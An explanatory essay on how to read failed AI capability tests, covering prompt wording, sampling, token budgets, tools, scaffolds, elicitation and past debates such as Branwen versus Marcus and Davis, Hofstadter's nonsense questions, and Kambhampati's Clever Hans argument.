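# When an AI model fails a test: weak prompts, real limits, and fair trials between prompters and evaluators

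## Prompts, test conditions and what a failed test can show

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it composes replies one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers don't program in the individual skills, so even they don't start with a list of what a new model can do. Researchers find out by giving it tasks and scoring its replies. Companies quote the scores when they sell models, governments use them to judge whether a model is dangerous, and academics use them to argue about what such machines can do at all.

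Many published results on AI models are failures. A paper reports that a model cannot plan, count letters or diagnose patients, and critics answer that the model would have passed with a better prompt, more time or a calculator. The critics are sometimes right, but in other cases their prompt gives away part of the answer.

### How a capability test runs

In an invented test task, a ferry leaves at 09:40 and every 35 minutes after that. A passenger reaches the pier at 13:05, and the model has to work out how many minutes she waits. The later boats leave at 10:15, 10:50, 11:25, 12:00, 12:35 and 13:10, so the answer is 5. Even if a model can work this out, an evaluator can still record a fail at almost every stage of the test.

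The prompt is the text that the evaluator gives to the model. If the prompt is "When is the next boat?", the model may well reply 13:10, which is true but will be marked wrong if the expected answer is 5. Layout alone can also affect the score. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) describes a test of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, on translation from French into English. With OpenAI's own prompt format and no examples, the 13-billion-parameter version scored 18.7 in the rerun (OpenAI had reported 22.4). With a prompt that only labelled the two languages, with a colon after each name, it scored 33.3.

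Good wording also doesn't carry over reliably from one model to the next. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), an elaborate prompt full of constraints scored 97% on GPT-4o, compared with 93% for a plain request for step-by-step reasoning, on a sample of 100 problems. On the later GPT-5, the elaborate prompt scored 97% and the plain request 99%, and on the full benchmark the elaborate prompt trailed by 2.36 points. Some evaluators therefore run the same questions under several prompts. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law-school admission test, tested eight models under three prompting conditions because earlier work had found that small changes in wording shift accuracy by several points.

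Evaluators often add worked examples to a prompt, which is called few-shot prompting; a prompt without examples is zero-shot. In the ferry task, an example whose answer is a clock time would encourage the model to answer with another clock time. Leaving out examples can also distort results, as *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models matched or beat the people. Yet a single example lowered GPT-3's score under the colon layout from 33.3 to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as the start of a story and continued it.

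A prompt can also limit how much a model reasons before it answers. "Reply with a number only" forces the model to commit to an answer in its first token, before it has listed any boats. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a transformer, the design behind most language models, cannot solve many multi-step problems in one pass. Each intermediate token the model writes adds computation, which is why asking it to think step by step (a "chain of thought") can turn a fail into a pass. Developers now train "reasoning models" to work this way, and evaluators can set how much these models reason.

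Chance affects test results because a model's output is sampled. For each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely token; at temperature 0, it always takes the most likely one. If our model solves the ferry problem in seven runs out of ten, an evaluator who runs it once has a 30% chance of recording a failure. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve this, because when the most likely tokens lead to a wrong answer, GPT-3 will give that answer every time. A comment in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* points out that this happens even if drawing several replies at temperature 1 and ranking them would nearly always produce the right answer. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, also reports large variance between identical runs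 at temperature 0.

A token budget caps how much text the model may produce or process. A model that writes out every departure could hit the cap at 12:35, with one boat still to list. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute measured the effect of larger budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), using a set-up that also let models submit repeated answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million increased scores by an average of 11.9 percentage points across six models. On HealthBench, which tests clinical reasoning, a far larger budget than usual added 0.3 points. A larger budget is worth trying, but nobody can assume without testing it that it would have turned a failure into a pass.

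Tools are programs that the model may call, such as a calculator or a Python interpreter. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse at letter-string puzzles when the alphabet was reordered, and concluded that the models lacked a general grasp of analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which these models did badly without Python. Whether withholding a tool is fair depends on what the test is meant to measure. Withholding Python is fair in a test of counting, but in a test of analogy it may cause a model to fail only because it counts badly.

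The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that feeds it prompts, gives it tools and memory, and runs it in steps. If a bug cuts off the last line of the ferry task, the model never sees the question. Scoring can also fail, for example when a program that expects "5" rejects "five minutes". For longer answers, evaluators often use a second language model as a judge, with its own prompt. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) treats the two prompts separately. On 50 scenarios, rewording the tested model's prompt raised the share of its reasoning that contained an error from 23% to 26%. That shift concerns the tested model's behaviour, whereas rewording the judge's prompt changes how that behaviour is measured.

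### What one success and one failure can support

If the model replies 5 without luck or help, it can solve this ferry problem under these conditions, and no later failure changes that. Inability is only one of many possible causes of a wrong reply. *GPT-3*, a blog post from the GPT-3 period, uses story openings produced by four slightly different prompts to argue that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". The asymmetry is partly logical, because a single success shows that some way of asking works, while showing that none works would require ruling out every prompt, budget and tool that nobody has tried.

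Cognitive scientists have an older pair of terms for this, performance and competence. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material may fail a test because of anxiety, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating. In their view, researchers studying language models use the distinction almost only to question a model's successes, and treat its failures as evidence that it lacks competence.

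Not every failure can be excused. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sets a sensible condition: one may still credit a model with an ability after a failure if there is a plausible explanation that is better than the absence of the ability. Its example is that models had trouble counting the letters in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so not see the letters directly, which makes the mistake closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. Blaming the prompt for a failure is a guess unless researchers check the explanation, which they can sometimes do directly. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that cannot reply in the format of a false-belief test (a test of whether it can follow what a character wrongly believes) may still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible endings.

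Successes can also mislead, first by suggesting a broader ability than the test showed. A correct answer of 5 doesn't show that the model can handle a timetable with 400 boats. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whole families of ordering problems and finds that even strong models do reasonably well up to a certain size but fall short across the family. A model can therefore score higher by solving larger problems without having a general method.

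A model that guesses blindly on a five-option question is right one time in five, and over five runs it has a 67% chance of being right at least once. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five independent runs. A blind guesser would still pass 26% of the time, so the rule screens out lucky guesses only where guesses are rarely right. They also removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

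Help is harder to spot. If a prompt for the ferry task mentions that a boat leaves at 13:10, the model only has to subtract, and a pass no longer shows that it can work through a timetable. This is solution leakage, where the prompt or scaffold supplies the part of the answer that the test was meant to measure. Software that reports whether an answer is correct can help in a subtler way, and a user whose question nobody has answered yet doesn't have such software. When McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tries added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it.

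Some researchers help models on purpose and are careful about what they conclude from the higher scores. *STaD* (2026) supplies models with intermediate steps, and scores rise on all three of its benchmarks. The paper treats the rise as a sign of which step was missing and explicitly denies that it reflects improved capability. It also counts a task as solved if any of the assisted versions is correct, so the model gets extra attempts as well as help. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models write scaffolds for weaker ones. On BigToM, a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, the best scaffolds reduce the benchmark to rules that the weaker model can follow. The paper proposes reading the result as a measure of the stronger model's ability. The same doubt about whose ability is being measured arises when a human expert writes the scaffold.

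### Elicitation, in good faith and otherwise

Elicitation is everything people do to get a model to show what it can do, including prompts, examples, tools, budget, repeated attempts and sometimes further training. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also includes set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise one another. It cites research that estimates the gains from elicitation are comparable to those from increasing the computing power used in training five- to twentyfold.

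The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator obtained and the score that better elicitation of the same model would obtain. Its size can't be measured until someone gets a higher score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a large gap from an earlier forecasting study, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified under low elicitation and 62.2% under high elicitation. An evaluator who stopped at 33% would have been at least 29 points short, and possibly more, since even better elicitation might raise the score above 62.2%.

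In good-faith elicitation, an evaluator makes a serious attempt to get the model to succeed and would report a success or a failure alike. A researcher who tries one prompt once and honestly reports the result is neutral but hasn't made a serious attempt. Nothing in the nested-sentence case suggests that Lakretz and colleagues wanted the models to fail. Even good-faith elicitation can underestimate or overestimate a model. METR's *Resources* warns that its own procedure, which asks evaluators to repair trivial failures before scoring, will produce an underestimate if they overlook a repairable failure and an overestimate if they repair one that reflects a real limit.

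Adversarial elicitation is elicitation, or a choice of test conditions, by a party that wants a particular result. The term causes confusion because that party may want the model to fail or to succeed. A critic searching for a prompt that makes a model look foolish wants it to fail, as does a developer that hopes its model will seem too weak to be dangerous. METR (2024) treats a marked drop in score after researchers exclude or redo runs as evidence of gaming. A company selling a product wants the model to succeed, as does a prompter trying to discredit a sceptical paper or a criminal trying to misuse the model. The same developer can want a high score in mathematics and a low one in weapons design.

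These motives matter more when a partisan reports a failure than when he reports a success. Anyone with the prompt and the model can rerun a successful test and look for leaked answers. A failure is harder to audit because there is no record of the attempts he chose not to make.

### Three questions behind one failing score

People use a failing score to answer three questions: what ordinary users will get from the model, what the most capable user could get from it, and what this kind of system can ever do. Each question needs different test conditions.

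A test of how well a model serves ordinary users should match how they will use it, even if that lowers its score. If the ferry company puts the model on its website, passengers will type "next boat??" and read the first reply. The evaluator should then include the effects of clumsy prompts, default settings and bad luck, which an expert's prompt would hide. Scoring should also reflect real use. McFadyen and colleagues normally credited a run if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or the last, which they call arguably closer to real use, scores fell on most benchmarks.

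The most capable user has skill, money and time. A failed test is informative about that person only if the testers tried at least as hard, with the best tools and a large budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) states that, in tests for misuse, evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Otherwise their result is a lower bound, and they cannot know how much more the model can do. Many users fall between the passenger and the expert attacker. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets, since the low end is relevant to misuse by people with few resources and the high end to what well-funded groups could do.

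What a kind of system can ever do is the hardest of these to test, because no single set of conditions settles it. The evidence has to cover several models and problems of increasing size, and there has to be some reason to expect the failure to persist in models that nobody has built yet. Theory can supply that reason, as with the result that a transformer cannot solve many multi-step problems in a single pass, however good the prompt is. But that result does not apply to a model that can write out its steps, so a claim about what such systems can never do has to state the conditions it covers.

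Published work often leaves out the test conditions. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, although the experiments concern particular models in particular configurations. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, 21.2% disclose whether reasoning was switched on. They did not rerun the experiments, so it is unknown how many of the reported failures would persist under better conditions.

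## The view that published failures mostly reflect weak prompts

Many experienced prompters think that most reported failures would disappear under better conditions. The best-known statement of this view comes from Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who began experimenting with GPT-3 in June 2020. He wrote that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge, but not its absence. "The question is not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works," he wrote. *GPT-3*, the blog post about story openings, made the same point in July 2020.

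Branwen's argument starts from how we judge people. A frightened or bored child can easily get a meaningless low score on an IQ test, but is unlikely to get a high one by accident. When about 4% of people in a survey agree that lizard people rule the earth, nobody concludes that those respondents can't think. Branwen wanted critics of GPT-3 to be equally careful and to rule out four ordinary causes of failure before claiming that language models will never do some task: too little room for text, a poor prompt, a token encoding that hides the letters, and unlucky sampling.

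The critics Branwen answered included the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) that the model has no idea what it is talking about. In one of their examples, someone absent-mindedly pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with the drinker's death. Branwen's general explanation for replies like this was that details in human writing are usually there because they matter. A story that dwells on an accidental ingredient and a blocked nose reads like the start of a poisoning, so death may be a sensible continuation even though it is a wrong answer about juice. We can't tell from the reply alone whether GPT-3 misunderstood the effects of the juice or was following the conventions of a poisoning story.

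Branwen retried prompts on which Marcus and Davis had reported failures, and wrote that when people showed him a GPT-3 failure, he had often found that the fault was theirs. He also objected to how the pair had searched for hard questions. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so they screened many questions through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a modified version of the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay tried the questions that had failed there on GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them and failed the rest.

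Evaluators and prompters both select their examples. In the 2022 collection *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis called the results "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and said he had left out about ten correct answers to one story. Prompters choose which failures to retry and tend to stop once a reply is right.

The model may also have changed between the failure and the retry. *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a question about a meaningless correlation, to which GPT-3 had given rambling answers about the prices of corn and krill. In later retries, GPT-3 always replied that there was no known reason for the correlation. If OpenAI had altered the model in the meantime, a successful retry is weak evidence that the original prompt was bad.

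### The nonsense questions

In 2020 Kevin Lacker gave GPT-3 an informal Turing test. It answered simple factual questions well, but its other answers included the claim that a blade of grass has one eye and the sentence "You sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle." These answers don't necessarily show that the model can't distinguish sense from nonsense.

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that GPT-3 was continuing the conversation as the AI in it would be likely to talk, rather than trying to give correct answers, and that nothing in Lacker's prompt suggested this AI could object to a question. Cammarata added an introduction describing a "brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of nonsense questions. GPT-3 then rejected questions it had previously answered. Cammarata said he hadn't tried many prompts, so he may have been lucky.

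Arram Sabeti, who also wrote the post about story openings, tested the idea further in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. He added more examples to the prompt and set the temperature to 0. By his count, GPT-3 accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions and rejected 14 of 15 nonsensical ones. Five of its seven mistakes on sensible questions were about things nobody could know, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar.

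These totals are a little generous. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", and Sabeti noticed that both of his examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. He added two sensible ones, asked again, and counted the question as a pass. He also tested GPT-3 on sensible rewrites of the nonsense examples in his prompt. It rejected six of the eight, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", apparently because they resembled the nonsense. Sabeti reported this problem, but his totals leave out the rewrites and five ordinary questions that GPT-3 answered correctly. With both groups included, GPT-3 accepted 36 of 49 sensible questions, or 73% instead of 81%.

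The argument resumed in June 2022, after Douglas Hofstadter published a new set of absurd exchanges with GPT-3 in *The Economist*. In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the user rictic replied with a shorter instruction and no examples. In it, rictic told GPT-3 to answer questions about "something that actually happened" and to say "yo be real" to nonsense (Willison, 2022, *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*).

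Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was rejecting questions because they were unusual, not because they were meaningless. If so, it would also reject meaningful questions that people rarely ask. He saw a flaw in rictic's wording too, since "yo be real" is a natural reply to a meaningful question that nobody could be expected to answer. His own prompt added a third option, "I don't know", and gave an example of each kind of reply. He asked 25 questions and published all of them.

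GPT-3 responded "yo be real" to four questions, but three of them were meaningful, including whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. The fourth was nonsense and asked for the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster. GPT-3 responded "I don't know" to 14 questions, including whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. It answered the other seven, five of them correctly. Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance at telling the three categories apart, but that the sample was very small and the model was certainly not reliable.

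The 14 "I don't know" replies came from Davis's prompt, so they aren't direct evidence against rictic's. But Davis also ran some of the questions with rictic's exact wording. GPT-3 still answered "yo be real" to the same questions, and it gave wrong answers where it had previously answered "I don't know".

Commenters on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* found similar mistakes. One asked about Warren Harding's great-grandparents and got the reply "yo be real". Another blamed bad sampling and repeated the test, drawing 20 replies to each question and keeping the one the model gave the highest probability. GPT-3 now answered several obscure questions with a statement that there was no record of the answer, which is much better than calling them nonsense. But it also replied "yo be real" when asked whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, a question it had answered correctly in the earlier run.

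A more interesting objection in the same thread was that the instruction makes the task easier. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so without a warning a model should assume that any given question is very unlikely to be nonsense. The commenter guessed at a probability of 1 in 10,000, rising to perhaps 1 in 3 once the model is told that some questions will be nonsense. To become 80% confident that a question is nonsense, a model starting at 1 in 3 needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 8, while a model starting at 1 in 10,000 needs evidence that multiplies them by about 40,000. Superficial clues, such as two words that seldom appear together, might be enough for the model that was warned. The numbers are invented, but any warning that makes nonsense more probable reduces the evidence a model needs to recognize it.

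So the prompters could fairly say that GPT-3's serious answers didn't show that it couldn't recognise nonsense, because a short instruction changed its behaviour in roughly the right direction, though Davis could fairly say that the instruction hadn't made it reliable. A prompt that told GPT-3 to reject every question would have caught all 15 of Sabeti's nonsense questions, so anyone who repairs a prompt also has to test it on questions that the old prompt handled well.

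### Old models, single prompts and missing tools

One common complaint from prompters is that papers reporting failures test outdated models. Andrew Mayne, who trains small models out of curiosity, complains in *Challenging AI Paper Claims with Practical Replication* that headlines about what AI can't do often concern models two or three years old. Hofstadter's examples became outdated even faster. According to commenters on rictic's post, ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, handled them correctly without special instructions. Hofstadter's results were still true of the model he used, and they would mislead only a reader who took them to be about AI in general.

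Another complaint is that testers, like Lacker with his nonsense questions, tried one prompt and never adjusted it. A third is that they withheld a tool the task obviously needed. Dustin Smith's *Was ChatGPT Set Up to Fail?* (2023) makes both complaints about a blog post by Hong Zhou of the publisher Wiley. Zhou had asked ChatGPT for recent papers on language models, and it invented some. The free version he used had no internet access and no data from after 2021. Smith gave Zhou's opening request, word for word, to Bing and Bard, which could search the web, and both found real papers.

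Smith also wrote a more detailed prompt, with which even ChatGPT produced useful recommendations. But this prompt asked for "seminal" papers, whereas ChatGPT had invented titles when Zhou asked for the latest ones. A model can recall famous old papers from its training, so Smith had partly replaced the question. (He is president of Hum, a company that sells AI products to publishers, and would presumably like publishers to think well of AI.)

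Mayne's own example goes beyond prompts to further training. The "reversal curse" paper reported that a model trained on facts in one direction, such as who wrote a book, couldn't answer in the other, such as which book that author wrote. In Mayne's account, the researchers put the question in the user's message and only the answer in the model's reply, although chat models learn mainly from the replies. He invented some books and authors, put the whole fact in the reply, and reports that the model could then answer both ways. However, he gives no scores, and his description doesn't make clear whether some of the new training examples already stated the facts in reverse, in which case the model didn't need to reverse anything.

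### Four words in a benchmark

Two further complaints are that a test leaves no room for reasoning and that its items are ambiguous or wrong. A benchmark of conversational implicature illustrates both. Implicature is what a speaker suggests without saying it. If you invite a friend to dinner tonight and she replies that she has an exam tomorrow, she means no. Ruis and colleagues asked 17 language models whether indirect replies like this meant yes or no, a task on which people averaged 86%.

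In *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication* (2025), Korde and Resnik set out to repeat the test on newer models. Three of the original study's six prompt templates began "Finish the following text:". Korde and Resnik thought this left the models too much freedom, so they changed it to "Finish the following text with yes or no:". They also changed the scoring program to accept a yes or no anywhere in a reply, rather than only at the end.

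With these changes, Command R+, a model from the company Cohere, averaged 79.8% without examples. An older Cohere model had scored 60.2% in the original study. Korde and Resnik could have put the difference down to progress, and say that they considered doing so. Instead they ran Command R+ again with the original wording. On the three templates they had never changed, it scored between 72.0% and 85.5%. The other three gave very different results:

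| Version of the three "Finish the following text" templates | Replies with a usable yes or no | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, no examples | 1.7–2.5% | 0.8–1.5% |
| Original wording, one example | 83.0–90.8% | 62.3–66.0% |
| "with yes or no" added, no examples | 100% | 78.8–80.3% |

Random guessing would score about 50% on this test, so a score near 1% suggests a problem other than poor understanding. Command R+ was producing text that contained neither of the two answer words. When the prompt included one four-word example, most of its replies became usable and about three quarters of those were correct, so the model already had the ability.

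Ruis and colleagues had themselves suggested that the older Cohere model did badly because, without examples, it was poorly calibrated between yes and no, so it would be unfair to say they had mistaken a formatting problem for a lack of understanding. The fault that Korde and Resnik found also can't explain the older model's score in the same way. A model that scores about 1% on three of six templates can't average much above 50%, even if it is perfect on the other three, and the older model averaged 60.2%.

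The benchmark does seem to have underestimated a model by giving it no chance to reason. Ruis and colleagues found that GPT-4 reached a level comparable to people's when its prompt included five examples with written-out reasoning. Some of the test items are also doubtful. In one, a parent who is asked about finding another school for the children replies "We're still shopping around", and the answer key says this means yes, so a model that understood the exchange would lose a mark. In another, someone asks whether a man ever fell behind on a run and hears "All the time, sir". That is a direct answer rather than an implicature, so a model could gain the mark without showing any grasp of implicature.

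Critics made the same two complaints in 2025 about an Apple study in which reasoning models failed at long puzzles.

Better wording didn't fix every model's failures. Korde and Resnik also used software that forces a model to reply in a fixed format, so that every reply contains an answer. With this software, Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, scored 55% to 56% on the three loosely worded templates. Adding "with yes or no" raised its scores only to between 59% and 61%, an increase that Korde and Resnik say may be due to chance. Unlike Command R+, which had failed to give its answers in the right form, Llama 3.2 gave answers in the right form that were often wrong.

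Wording still mattered within the fixed format. The software required a name for the answer field, and changing that name from "answer_is_yes" to "implicature_value" lowered GPT-4o's average from 80.3% to 70.2%.

### Prompting as a way to study models

Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that prompting is one of the best ways to find out what models do, even if it seems a nuisance when a field name can lower a model's score by ten points. Developers train language models instead of programming them, so the paper compares a model to a new kind of organism. Biologists learn a great deal about an animal by changing its surroundings and watching how it behaves. Researchers can do the same with a language model by changing its prompt, without access to its internal workings.

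The paper's best example is chain-of-thought prompting. Researchers discovered it by trying out prompts, years before developers built it into reasoning models. Anyone who had tested the earlier models only by asking for quick answers would have underestimated them.

Prompting can also reveal limits. The "Sparks" paper, an exploratory study of GPT-4, reported many surprising abilities. "Embers of Autoregression" later used careful prompting to show that some of them were narrow. Models could work with ciphers that shift each letter by 1, 3 or 13 places, which are common on the internet, but did far worse with other shifts. The prompts ask for the same procedure each time, so bad prompting in general doesn't explain why the uncommon shifts are harder. A failure like this is much more informative than a single bad reply.

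Holtzman and Tan also answer the charge that trying many prompts is like p-hacking, where a researcher analyses data in many ways and reports the best-looking result. They reply that a model on its own just assigns probabilities to text. It must be combined with a prompt and a method of drawing replies to form a complete system that can be tested. If a better prompt gets a better result, the system that includes that prompt has the capability, much as a program's speed belongs to the program running on particular hardware.

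I think this is a good reply to someone who wants to remove prompts from testing, but it doesn't solve the problem of p-hacking. If a prompter tries 200 prompts on 20 questions and reports the best score, some of that score is probably luck, which testing the winning prompt on new questions would reveal. The reply also limits what prompters can claim. If capabilities belong to the whole system, then a success shows what the model can do with that prompt, just as a failure shows what it couldn't do with another.

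### How much trying is enough

Branwen's rule is hard to dispute when an evaluator has tried one careless prompt, but it becomes a problem when someone uses it to defend a claim that a model has an ability. There is always another prompt to try, so if they blame every failure on the prompt, no experiment could refute the claim.

The question of whether any prompt works is also too easy to answer if taken literally, because it allows solution leakage. Prompters don't mean to allow that, so they need to say what a prompt may contain as well as how long evaluators must search. Holtzman and Tan call for more prompt optimisation but don't say when an evaluator has done enough.

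Branwen's own position was more reasonable than the slogan. He asked whether critics had tried several strategies, chosen sensible settings and looked at where the replies went wrong, all of which an evaluator can do in a finite amount of time. He also accepted some failures as real. In a parity test with 0 or 1 as the answer, he checked the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the two digits. They stayed almost exactly equal however many examples he added, which he took to show that the model was learning nothing from them. Another prompt might still have worked, but he drew this conclusion because he had looked for signs of partial success and found none.

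Someone who believes that a model can do a task could commit to a similar standard before testing starts. For the ferry timetable, a prompter might claim that the model can handle 400 boats, and agree to give up the claim if the model fails on new timetables despite 50 serious prompts and a generous token budget. Fifty is arbitrary, and a sceptic may want fewer prompts or a prompter more, but setting a limit in advance would let a failure count against the claim.

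In this view, published failures *mostly* reflect weak prompts. The cases here can't establish how often that happens, because people picked them to make a point. Summers-Stay's result of one half comes closest to a rate, but Marcus and Davis had used a game to select those questions for difficulty. To estimate the real proportion, researchers would have to draw published failures at random and rerun them on the same versions of the models, many of which companies have since withdrawn. Korde and Resnik had to test Command R+ because the Cohere model in the original study was no longer available.

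## The view that a skilled prompter's help should not count

Holtzman and Tan defend prompting by saying that a capability belongs to the model and its prompt together. Sceptics can then ask how much of it came from the prompt. Someone who spends a week finding the one wording that works has contributed their own effort and knowledge, and most users will never see that wording. Sceptics therefore want tests to use ordinary wording, and they give a model little credit for a task it can do only with an expert's help.

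### Abilities that survive rewording

The argument from robustness starts with how teachers judge students. *Deflating Deflationism* imagines a student who does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests from other teachers. The tutor would begin to wonder whether he had cheated or memorised the questions. The paper sets out the same reasoning for models in three steps:

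1. A model with some ability should succeed at every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. We should therefore be less confident that the ability explains the model's successes on the others.

A failure of this kind only lowers our confidence, and it does so more when the change was small. A model that solves the ferry problem but fails when the ferry becomes a bus has probably not learned to read timetables.

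*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) collects many cases in which models failed after small changes to a test. When researchers reworded questions about facts and sentence meanings, ChatGPT changed between 20% and 40% of its answers. Reordering the options in multiple-choice questions shifted accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. On a set of arithmetic problems, changing the names and numbers lowered models' scores by 1 to 9 points, and adding an irrelevant detail lowered them by up to 65. In the ferry task, for example, a model told that the boat has 40 seats might subtract 40 from the waiting time. Even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 17 points lower when problems included irrelevant details.

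The results on answer order are the hardest to excuse. Someone who knows the answer to a multiple-choice question will pick it wherever it appears in the list. By contrast, a model that loses 1 to 9 points when the names and numbers change keeps most of its score, so it must have learned more than the original answers.

Fodor also argues against tuned prompts even when they reveal nothing about the answers. Coaching people for an IQ test raises their scores but makes those scores worse predictors of how they will do at other things. A prompt tuned to one benchmark could have the same effect. The score would be real, but it would be a less reliable guide to performance on tasks outside the benchmark, which are usually the reason for running the test. Fodor cites a study of planning in which step-by-step prompts worked well only when researchers tailored them to each type of problem.

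Much of this evidence is now old. Fodor wrote in February 2025, before anyone had properly evaluated the first reasoning models, and he expected them to have the same weakness.

### The Clever Hans argument

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Hans became famous for doing arithmetic. Van der Linden, in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, describes how people would ask Hans for seven plus five and he would tap his hoof twelve times. But Hans was watching his questioners, who unknowingly made tiny movements when he reached the right number. He did badly when the questioner didn't know the answer.

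Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks people who prompt language models can make the same mistake. His group had tested models on planning problems such as Blocks World, in which the model must find a series of moves to turn one arrangement of blocks into another. GPT-4 solved about 30% of these. The group then renamed the actions and objects, which left the problems unchanged. Conventional planning programs had no trouble with the renamed problems, but GPT-4's score fell sharply. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) concluded that GPT-4 had been retrieving familiar patterns instead of planning.

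Some researchers had reported getting better results when they read a model's plan, pointed out problems and asked it to try again. Kambhampati objected that the model may only be guessing while a person who knows the right answer steers it, perhaps without meaning to. In that case, he wrote, the credit "falls squarely on the human in the loop".

The ferry task shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model gives the right answer, 5 minutes, in one try out of five. A tester who knows the answer responds "Are you sure?" to every wrong reply and stops at the first right one. If the tries are independent, the model will reach 5 within ten tries in 89% of conversations (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Although "Are you sure?" contains no information about ferries, the tester's decision to stop depends on knowing the answer. A passenger who doesn't know it can't tell when to stop, so she can't raise the model's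 success rate from 20% to 89% this way.

Kambhampati would ask of any such result whether a person or a program prompts the model again, who certifies the final answer, and whether the new prompts add knowledge about the problem or just tell the model to try harder. He prefers to have a program check each plan and send the errors back to the model. This shows what each part of the system contributed and works for a user who doesn't know the answer, though it doesn't make the model a better planner.

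The argument doesn't apply to all prompting. A prompter writes an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt before seeing any reply, and so has no opportunity to steer the model. An earlier version of the essay, in Communications of the ACM, used the name "chain-of-thought prompting" for steering a model by hand, but the later version dropped the name.

Newer models do much better under conditions that Kambhampati should accept. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave models 360 newly generated planning tasks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best conventional planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231, but GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, so GPT-5 still relied partly on familiar words.

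Gemini's reasoning also showed that it often recognised disguised puzzles, so it may have been drawing on similar ones from its training. But it recognised them in only four of the eight task types. In the other four, it solved 141 tasks with ordinary names and 134 with random ones. Kambhampati's renaming test is still good, but his conclusion about GPT-4 doesn't apply to the best later models.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

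It's not always clear what testing a model without help would mean. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize released in March 2026. On each turn, the model sees one or more grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of possible actions. Nobody tells it what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win, but someone still has to decide how to present the game. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that a harness can show the grid as an image, as symbols, as a summary of objects or as a list of what has changed, and that the benchmark doesn't specify which.

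ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions people need by the number the model needs and squaring the result, so a model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores nothing.

At the launch, ARC Prize kept scaffolds made for these games off its official leaderboard. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence, and a person who writes strategies into a harness can raise the score without making the model better at anything else. To illustrate the problem, ARC Prize published a harness that gets 100% on the 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves. Developers can submit scaffolds to the ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard instead, where entries must be general purpose and reproducible, though ARC Prize doesn't verify most of the scores.

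The foundation had also hired researchers to write harnesses with three of the public games in mind, and then tried these harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with and without it. ARC Prize took this as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the three, so the harness carried over to one unseen game and failed on another.

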